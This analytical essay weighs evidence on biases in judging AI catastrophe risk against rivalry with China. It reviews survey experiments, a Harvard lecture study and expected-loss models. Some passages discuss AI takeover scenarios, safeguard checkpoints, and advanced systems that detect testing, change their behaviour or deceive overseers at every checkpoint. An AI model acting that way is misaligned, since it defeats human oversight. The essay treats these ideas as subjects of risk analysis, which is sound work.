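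Random assignment still doesn't show which part of a message mattered. An article that names a rival, quotes a celebrity and describes a war could persuade people through any of the three.

### The 2019 arms-race experiment

GovAI's 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans included a randomised experiment, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. As the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that an AI arms race was beginning and that the United States and China were spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military uses. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups read one short news article:

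- **Stay ahead:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **War risk:** the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

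Respondents then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the war-risk article clearly changed people's answers. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but it is unclear what this percentage measures. The appendix, the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, has no table of effects for this experiment. If half the control group agreed, a fall of 27 percentage points would leave 23% agreeing, while a relative fall of 27% would leave about 37%. The figure could also mean 0.27 points on a numerical scale, which the appendix uses for some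 other answers. That might be a modest change.

The result could also be a fluke. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. Even if no article had any effect, the probability that at least one comparison would be significant at the 5% level could be as high as 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

Fear of war cannot fully explain the result, because the article quoting Hawking contained the same warning and had no clear effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive, or perhaps the appeal to common humanity distracted people from the danger.

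The control group had also read about China's spending, so the experiment measured the added effect of the "stay ahead" article on people who were already thinking about the rival. Because it didn't test how they would have answered if no one had mentioned China, the article's failure doesn't show that a rival has no influence.

Many respondents did not see the two policies as alternatives. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. It was −0.12 among those who read the war-risk article, which Zhang and Dafoe take as a sign that the article made the policies seem more incompatible. But each group had only about 500 people, so the −0.12 could easily be off by 0.09 in either direction. Americans still seem to combine the two aims. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle,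 2026), respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but preferred governance that involved several countries or partnerships with companies.

The experiment is eight years old, predates ChatGPT, and did not concern misalignment. The catastrophe in the war-risk article was a war between two countries, so the article may have made people more afraid of human conflict without making them warier of an AI system with its own aims.

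### News stories about AI

More recent experiments have tested messages about AI itself. In May 2024, American researchers randomly assigned people to read a 426-word article about AI's benefits, a 405-word article about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with the definition, the benefits article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article did not significantly change it.

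The comparison with the control group may be skewed because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to rush through. Impatient people may therefore have been more common in the control group, which ended with 1,330 people, compared with 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. Comparing the two article groups with each other largely avoids this problem. Their ratings differed by 1.20 points, a large effect for about 400 words of text.

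Neither article focused on misalignment. The risks article described everyday harms, such as students failing to learn to write, so the experiment mainly shows that many people's opinions of AI are easy to move in either direction.

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe worry that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

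The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a higher rating after becoming convinced that AI has the power to destroy humanity, without thinking it any more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact.

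The evidence on distraction is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found a non-significant rise of 0.11 points. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, which rules out a drop as large as the second experiment's, at least for its American participants.

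Weber suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry. If worry about one danger always displaced worry about another, the catastrophe headlines should have reduced concern about present harms more consistently. But participants rated each danger separately and, unlike a government, did not have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether a story about a human enemy displaces concern about AI.

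### A warning that people can picture

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They recommend talking about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Their argument concerns public engagement rather than how likely people think extinction is. The As-If Machine, which helped people write themselves into a story about an unfamiliar risk, is one attempt to relate such risks to people's lives.

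A real event may also make the risk vivid. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consultancy ran in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to register their reactions to a script. The July script backed its warning of catastrophe by citing the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. By August, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and the script cited that instead. Participants now found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified.

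They also began to mention films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. This looks like the availability heuristic, since the break-in gave people a concrete case and reminded them of stories they already knew. But the August script included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounded like science fiction, which may have prompted the references.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August groups met later and heard a script that also differed in other ways. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants received much better. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and a message can persuade people without making their estimates more accurate.

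Even so, the focus groups suggest one reason polls showed no clear rise in fear after the break-ins. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before Engagious told them about it, and people can't easily recall an event they never heard of. News of the incidents had spread further by late September, so this explanation is weaker for the later polls.

The groups also discussed China. Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not restrain China, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement because their concern about China made them want rules that applied to both countries.

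### A public lecture at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience for probabilities, which few message tests do. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded.

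Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was because 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges (40–60% and 60–80%), so a few people changing their answers can move it by 20 points. Of the 89, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

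Kestin and Soares calculate that the balance of upward over downward moves was 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting explanation than if both directions were equally likely. That makes random wavering implausible, but it does not show what caused the rise. There was no control group, so we can't know how the same people would have answered after an hour in which nobody argued that AI was dangerous. Thinking about the question for an hour might have been enough to raise some estimates. After hearing the speaker's case, people might also have given the answer they thought he wanted, even anonymously.

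Selection also limits the result. About 180 people came to an event with an alarming title, and 40 who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, results from the 89 people who answered both would overstate how persuasive the evening was. The rise was real for those 89, but other audiences might react differently.

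People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something important that the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weak arguments. A control group could show whether the event changed people's estimates, but not whether the new estimates were better.

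To measure the event's effect, the organisers could have randomly assigned half the people who wanted to attend to hear Soares and the other half to hear a physics lecture of the same length, then asked both groups the same questions before and after. If estimates rose by six points after the talk on AI and by four after the physics lecture, the AI talk would account for only about two points of the rise. A third group could have heard an equally skilled speaker argue that the danger is exaggerated, which would show how much people follow whoever they have just heard.

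### One crisis with two dangers

Researchers have run experiments on threats from China that don't involve AI. For instance, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* tested whether such a threat makes American partisans less hostile to each other and found no significant reduction in hostility. The closest available test of AI risk and rivalry with China together is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot study. Its 42 participants came from a Telegram channel connected with LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk.

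About half of the participants, chosen at random, imagined being president of the United States during a crisis. Advisers told them that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself and that China would soon give it control of the country's systems, including the military. The advisers recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of this group, which would be about 8 people, authorised one. Both groups then estimated the chances of American–Chinese cooperation over the next 100 years.

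| Form of cooperation | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual, robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The combined difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). Picturing a hostile China did not make these participants more pessimistic about working with it. Perhaps they thought such a frightening crisis would force the two countries to cooperate.

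The pilot's story combined a secretive rival with an AI that might escape control, so the results cannot show which danger led a participant to order the strike. Participants also never had to choose between the two dangers, and the story gave no odds for either, so their answers cannot reveal probability neglect.

### A test that could separate the explanations

No published experiment seems to vary both dangers separately and ask people to choose between them. An experiment could give each participant the choice in the worked example, where an AI catastrophe is ten times as bad as an attack. It would randomly set the chance of an attack at 10% or 1% and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% or 0.5%.

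| Chance of attack | Chance of AI catastrophe | Expected loss without the AI | Expected loss with the AI | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | Use |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.05 | Refuse |

Researchers would also vary the description of each danger. A plain description of the attack might give the expected deaths in one sentence, while a vivid one would add the enemy leader's name, his threats and the story of one family. The AI catastrophe would be described in either a bare summary or a step-by-step story. With two probabilities and two descriptions for each danger, there would be 16 versions. The vivid and plain versions would have to state the same losses, and researchers should check afterwards that participants remembered them as equal. Otherwise a vivid story might sway participants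 by making the disaster seem bigger.

After choosing, participants would say what they personally believed the chance of each danger to be. This question matters because people don't always accept the odds an experimenter gives them. Suppose the results for the rival, averaged over the AI versions, were as follows:

| Description of the rival | Use the AI when told 10% | Use the AI when told 1% |
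|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% |
| Vivid | 65% | 60% |

Lower odds reduce use of the AI by 30 percentage points with the plain description but by only 5 with the vivid one. This would be evidence of probability neglect if readers of the vivid description still believed the figures they were given.

If people told the chance was 1% believed it was closer to 10%, the vivid description would have changed their judgment of the probability. In a third possible pattern, 75% of people would use the AI when told the chance was 10%, and 45% would use it when told 1%. The vivid description would then have made people more willing to use the AI at both probabilities without making them less responsive to the difference. This would suggest a stronger aversion to being attacked rather than probability neglect.

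A vivid story about AI could likewise make people who accept both figures refuse the system almost as often at 0.5% as at 2%. The experiment could therefore show probability neglect for both dangers, or for neither.

Another set of participants should receive the same descriptions without probabilities and estimate the chances themselves, as officials often must. If those who read a vivid account gave higher estimates, that would show the account had changed how likely they thought the outcome was. The researchers should randomize whether people estimate before or after choosing. Asking first could draw their attention to the odds, while asking afterwards could lead them to invent a probability that justifies their choice.

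Such an experiment would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how strongly two groups respond to the odds. Detecting a simple 10-point difference between two groups takes only about 800 in total, but here researchers must compare two differences, each with its own random error. They would also need additional participants to estimate the chances themselves. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for a single online experiment, so researchers could recruit enough members of the public, though not enough senior officials.

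## The dispute over which danger is exaggerated

People who disagree about AI policy accuse one another of the biases that psychologists study. Critics of the AI race with China say that fear of a familiar enemy leads people to overlook the danger from misaligned AI. Sceptics of AI extinction say that the gripping story of rogue superintelligence distracts people from more likely harms. Supporters of the race think they have judged the threat from China about right, because its power and ambitions are on record.

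### Fear of China as the bias

Yudkowsky (2006) made an early version of the critics' argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a book chapter published in 2008. He suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He also imagines people paying more for diplomacy to stop China from waging war with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) than for a defence against such an attack from anyone. The Chinese attack is more vivid, even though the defence would cover more cases.

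He has no data on that choice, though he describes a real one that resembles it. Johnson and colleagues, who ran the study of flight insurance to London, also asked business students bound for Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. The students would pay most for the narrowest cover, an average of $17.19 for the flight home, compared with $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. But all three policies concerned terrorism, so the result does not show what naming an enemy adds to the amount people would pay.

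His evidence on scope neglect, the tendency to respond weakly to the size of a loss, bears more directly on the government's choice. In one experiment, people would accept an average tax rise of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in yearly deaths from chlorinated water raised what people would pay only fourfold. If payments rise as a power of the number of deaths, that power is about 0.22 (log 4 / log 600), and a loss ten times as large counts for only about 1.7 times as much (10^0.22). Officials who reacted this way in the worked example would weigh the AI at 0.02 × 1.7 = 0.034 and the rival at 0.10, so they would turn the system on.

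Probability neglect therefore leads officials to refuse the AI's help, as the drug experiments suggested, while scope neglect leads them to accept it because they ignore the scale and compare only a 10% chance with a 2% chance. The critics' argument depends on scope neglect being the stronger error among officials, which nobody has measured.

Yudkowsky also describes experiments by Finucane and colleagues, in which telling people about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks, although the information had no logical bearing on the risks. An AI system might likewise seem safer merely because people expect it to end the threat from a rival. Yudkowsky admits to a similar reaction, since he expected more benefit from AI than from any other technology and at first felt no anxiety about it.

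Critch's *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, drafted in 2018 and published some years later, lists biases he thought had replicated well. They include scope neglect, the illusion of control, the tendency to persist with a failing plan, and optimism about one's own risks compared with other people's. Another is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. A review of 208 experiments found that effect reliable, and it could lead developers to trust a system simply because they work with it every day.

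Critch's list includes neither availability nor vividness, and most of the biases on it could just as easily make a government underestimate the danger of a war. Leaders can imagine that they control a crisis, or expect a conflict to go better for them than for others. Mere exposure is the most likely exception, since officials might use the AI daily but rarely meet the rival's leaders. Critch also concedes that scope neglect could lead people to overestimate AI risk, though he thought in 2018 that overestimation was not holding back AI development. OpenAI has since cancelled a release over safety concerns, but that doesn't show that anyone overestimated the danger.

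Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the most recent statement of the critics' case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that by racing towards superintelligence the United States would risk losing the race, starting a war with China and losing control of the AI. They expect policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The students in Sherman and colleagues' study made the inference that Rendall and colleagues warn against, judging an illness less likely because it was hard to picture. This answer removes one reason for giving the danger a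 low probability, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high.

Disbelief in superintelligence also complicates the charge of bias. Officials who think it is science fiction have little reason to fear a Chinese version, and Rendall and colleagues say that such complacency could make a preventive war less likely. The charge would be much stronger against an official who took the prospect of Chinese superintelligence seriously but called it far-fetched when engineers described his own country losing control of the technology.

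### AI extinction as the vivid story

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in which prominent researchers called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected that extinction by AI was a well-known Hollywood plot and extremely unlikely. They worried that focusing on it would draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. They argued that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

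Some critics compare the case for worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that damnation is so terrible that one should believe in God whether or not he exists. In effect, they accuse those who worry of probability neglect. If a loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so the odds no longer matter.

The objection is sound against anyone who reasons that way, but a person can fear extinction without doing so. In the worked example, refusing the system is right only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If the catastrophe were 1,000 times as bad as the rival's attack, instead of ten times, the threshold would fall to 0.01% (0.10 / 1,000). Someone who would stop refusing the system if the chance fell below that threshold is paying attention to probability.

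Richards and colleagues also argue that researchers who really believed in the danger would want to stop AI research, and that most do not want this. This argument was never conclusive, because a researcher might keep working if she believed that others would carry on without her. It is weaker now that the heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

A later essay in the same magazine, Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains that present harms "dissolve into background noise" beside talk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that such talk distracts the public from present harms. Among policymakers, the extinction story seems to have lost influence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) says they tend to dismiss the danger as speculative, and reports that they shifted away from it at the Paris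 AI summit that year. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, note that one of Trump's first acts in office was to rescind a Biden order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. If a vivid story was driving policy in Washington by then, it was more likely the one about China.

The sceptics have a stronger case about films, and Yudkowsky agrees with them. He complains that journalists mention *The Terminator* as if it had really happened and might happen again, which he calls generalising from fictional evidence. But films can also mislead people into feeling safe, since in many of them somebody saves the world. They also tend to show machines that hate people, whereas Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned about a system that harms people as a by-product of some other goal. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who bears ants no malice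 but floods their anthill to build a dam. An official who dismisses murderous robots as silly may therefore wrongly think he has dealt with misalignment.

### Detailed scenarios and the conjunction fallacy

The best-known recent story about AI takeover is *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it "speculative science fiction" and describes its two endings, one with safety rules and a benevolent AI and one in which an AI takes over the galaxy. American developers in the story keep going partly because they fear losing to China, so readers can more clearly picture both that loss and an AI takeover.

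A sceptic could fairly raise the conjunction fallacy here, since every added detail makes a forecast less probable but may make it more convincing. Yudkowsky accepts the point and cites his own forecast as an example. He once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later called this "complete gibberish".

But he adds that reassurances can be just as detailed. Someone may say that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one would be enough for disaster. Extinction has many possible causes, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen.

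Whether this reply works depends on how the safeguards are arranged. Richards and colleagues describe several checkpoints. A superintelligent AI would need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories until these were all automated, and it could not kill on a huge scale without controlling weapons. They argue that people would see each of these steps coming and could intervene.

Suppose five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of one another. If all five must fail to cause a catastrophe, the chance of one is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If any single failure is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The sceptics assume the first arrangement and Yudkowsky the second. Which is right depends on how AI systems and economies work, and pointing to a bias can't settle it.

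It matters just as much whether the safeguards would fail independently. If there were a 2% chance that one system could deceive the people at every checkpoint, the overall risk would be at least 2%, however many checkpoints there were. Rendall and colleagues point out that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that the failures would be independent. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to resist manipulation by AI, but they don't estimate how well this would work.

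Readers can at least check a scenario's details. Brookings said the key premise of *AI 2027* was that AI agents would greatly help with AI research by the end of 2025. In July 2025, it saw "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing such work even as well as an ordinary technician. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. The premise has held up better than its critics expected, though the later steps leading to a takeover remain untested.

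### China as a documented threat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy to stay ahead of China.

He did consider misalignment. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe. On this view, winning the race reduces the danger from AI, because a country that is only just ahead cannot risk pausing. They object, on grounds unrelated to bias, that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent this, that it would then accept American terms, and that an American government with such a lead would choose to use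 it for safety.

The Trump administration has shown less interest in giving up some of the US lead in AI for the sake of safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with the triple-risk paper, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as saying it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. When calls for a slowdown grew that September, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the country was leading China and would continue to do so.

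These statements describe different dangers. Aschenbrenner feared that a superintelligent AI in Chinese hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a distraction, and that David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Losing customers to Chinese firms would be a far smaller loss than subjugation, and would justify accepting far less risk from an untrusted AI.

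The government's conduct leaves its beliefs unclear. Rendall and colleagues note that it allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if officials thought China was close to a decisive weapon. Sacks answers that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China learning to make its own chips. His argument is reasonable if the contest is over markets, but acting on it is much riskier if Aschenbrenner is right.

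### What China says it wants

Supporters of the race can point to real evidence. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, convinced many Americans that Chinese firms could compete.

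There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not centralized the country's computing power, which a state project on that scale would require. China's Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

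Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar passage from a Transformer article, which says that the real race is between companies based mainly in the United States. These sources are not independent, because much of the Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

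Published plans are also weak evidence about secrets. As an illustration, suppose an analyst starts with a 30% belief that China has a hidden programme to build superintelligence. If there were no such programme, she would expect public plans to say little about it 90% of the time. If there were one, she might still expect this 60% of the time. After reading the plans, her estimate should be

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 22%

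The documents should lower her estimate, but not by much. Evidence that is harder to hide, such as huge purchases of chips or electricity, would be more informative. Such evidence would have helped American scientists in the 1940s who assumed that Germany must also be pursuing an atomic bomb.

A country can also be dangerous without wanting superintelligence. The rival that the government is weighing against AI misalignment threatens it with missiles and submarines, and China's AI+ Initiative gives no evidence about whether China would attack Taiwan. Showing that the AI race is largely a fiction would undermine only one of the reasons for fearing China.

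### Whether the race story is an availability cascade

In an availability cascade, repetition makes a danger easier to recall, and social pressure and deliberate promotion keep the repetition going. The race story has clearly been repeated often, and much of that repetition, including the examples in Transformer, comes from people with something to gain.

| Who | Argument | What they sought |
|---|---|---|
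| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions would leave America behind Chinese competitors | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | A larger military AI budget |
| Opponents of a California safety bill, 2024 | The bill would let China take the lead | No compulsory safety testing |
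| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". Anthropic and Nvidia used the same contest to argue for opposite policies (see the last two rows of the table).

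The story seems to have spread from industry to the Senate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. Senators from both parties have told the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz saying that America has to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying much the same.

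Dissent can also draw political attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Anyone who believed this would have good reason to mention China, whether or not they feared it.

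Nobody has shown that repetition made a Chinese victory easier to recall and therefore seem more likely. Most Americans tell pollsters they put safety ahead of the race, so the public seems to have resisted the message. The 2019 experiment likewise found no clear effect from an article about staying ahead of China. Lobbying is a simpler explanation for much of the policy, because a company can persuade a committee to drop a rule without changing anyone's sense of the odds. Transformer also traces Biden's chip controls partly to a small group of officials who had worked together and had similar ideas about AGI.

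Some of the surges in concern also followed real news: the race story spread quickly after China published its 2017 plan, and again after DeepSeek released its model. The story therefore has the promoters and the social pressure of a cascade, but we can still only guess whether it has the psychology of one. The same is true of warnings about extinction, which also have promoters. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) observed that potential business revenue motivated some of the people then issuing warnings about AI.

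Few arguments in this dispute would survive if financial ties were enough to discredit them. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's China policy. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Meta gives money to Brookings. Knowing who gains from a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but it can't replace checking.

### Why a biased belief can still be true

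Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning that every unwelcome truth will seem to fit some psychological error. He advises anyone who suspects a bias to refute the factual mistakes first, and asks why the psychology would matter if there are none.

Showing that an expert is biased can discredit her warning, but it doesn't change the other evidence about the danger. Suppose that other evidence puts the danger at 2%, and the expert then sounds the alarm. If she would do so 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, her alarm should raise the estimate to about 6% (0.018 / 0.312). If she turns out to be so biased that she would sound the alarm 90% of the time in either case, her alarm carries no information, and the estimate returns to 2%.

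The same applies to an official who fears China because of a film or a newspaper advertisement. Anyone who learns this has reason to ignore his fear and go back to the intelligence reports, which may themselves justify alarm.

Accusations of bias are also too easy to make, because availability can be used to explain any estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A critic can attribute a low estimate to a failure to imagine the catastrophe and a high one to exposure to too many films about it. A critic who wants to be believed should make a prediction that could turn out wrong, for example that an official's estimate will fall after he reads a plain summary of the facts it was based on.

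### What each side would have to show

Racing differs from the choice in the worked example because it would not remove the threat from the rival. It would change several risks at once, and these changes matter more than how large each risk is to begin with. A race is worth running if

(r₀ − r₁)R > (w₁ − w₀)W + (a₁ − a₀)L

where r is the chance that the rival comes to dominate, w the chance of war and a the chance of an AI catastrophe, each without a race (0) and with one (1). R, W and L are the sizes of the three losses.

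Suppose racing cuts the chance that a rival dominates the country, a loss of 1, from 10% to 4%. This reduces the expected loss by 0.06. Suppose it also raises the chance of war, a loss of 2, from 1% to 2%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe, a loss of 10, from 2% to 3%. These increases add 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 to the expected loss, which is more than 0.06, so the country should not race. If the chance of an AI catastrophe rose only to 2.2%, they would add 0.04, and the country should race.

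Critics of the race would therefore have to show that racing makes an AI catastrophe appreciably more likely. Rendall and colleagues give plausible reasons, such as less time for safety research and more secrecy, but they don't estimate the increase. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is a forecast of how AI will behave, not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much a race would raise that likelihood.

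Sceptics of AI extinction risk would have to show that the checkpoints are independent enough to keep the risk tiny even when governments are in a hurry. "Extremely unlikely" could mean one in fifty or one in a million, and these lead to different decisions in the worked example. Sceptics would also have to estimate how much protection against present harms a country loses by attending to extinction risk.

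Supporters of the race must show that it would reduce the chance of Chinese domination. If China is not yet racing and an American push provokes it to start, r₁ could be higher than r₀. Supporters must also establish Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes AI safer. If he is right, a₁ is lower than a₀, and the largest harm in the calculation becomes a benefit. That would require the leading country to slow down while its rival was still close behind.
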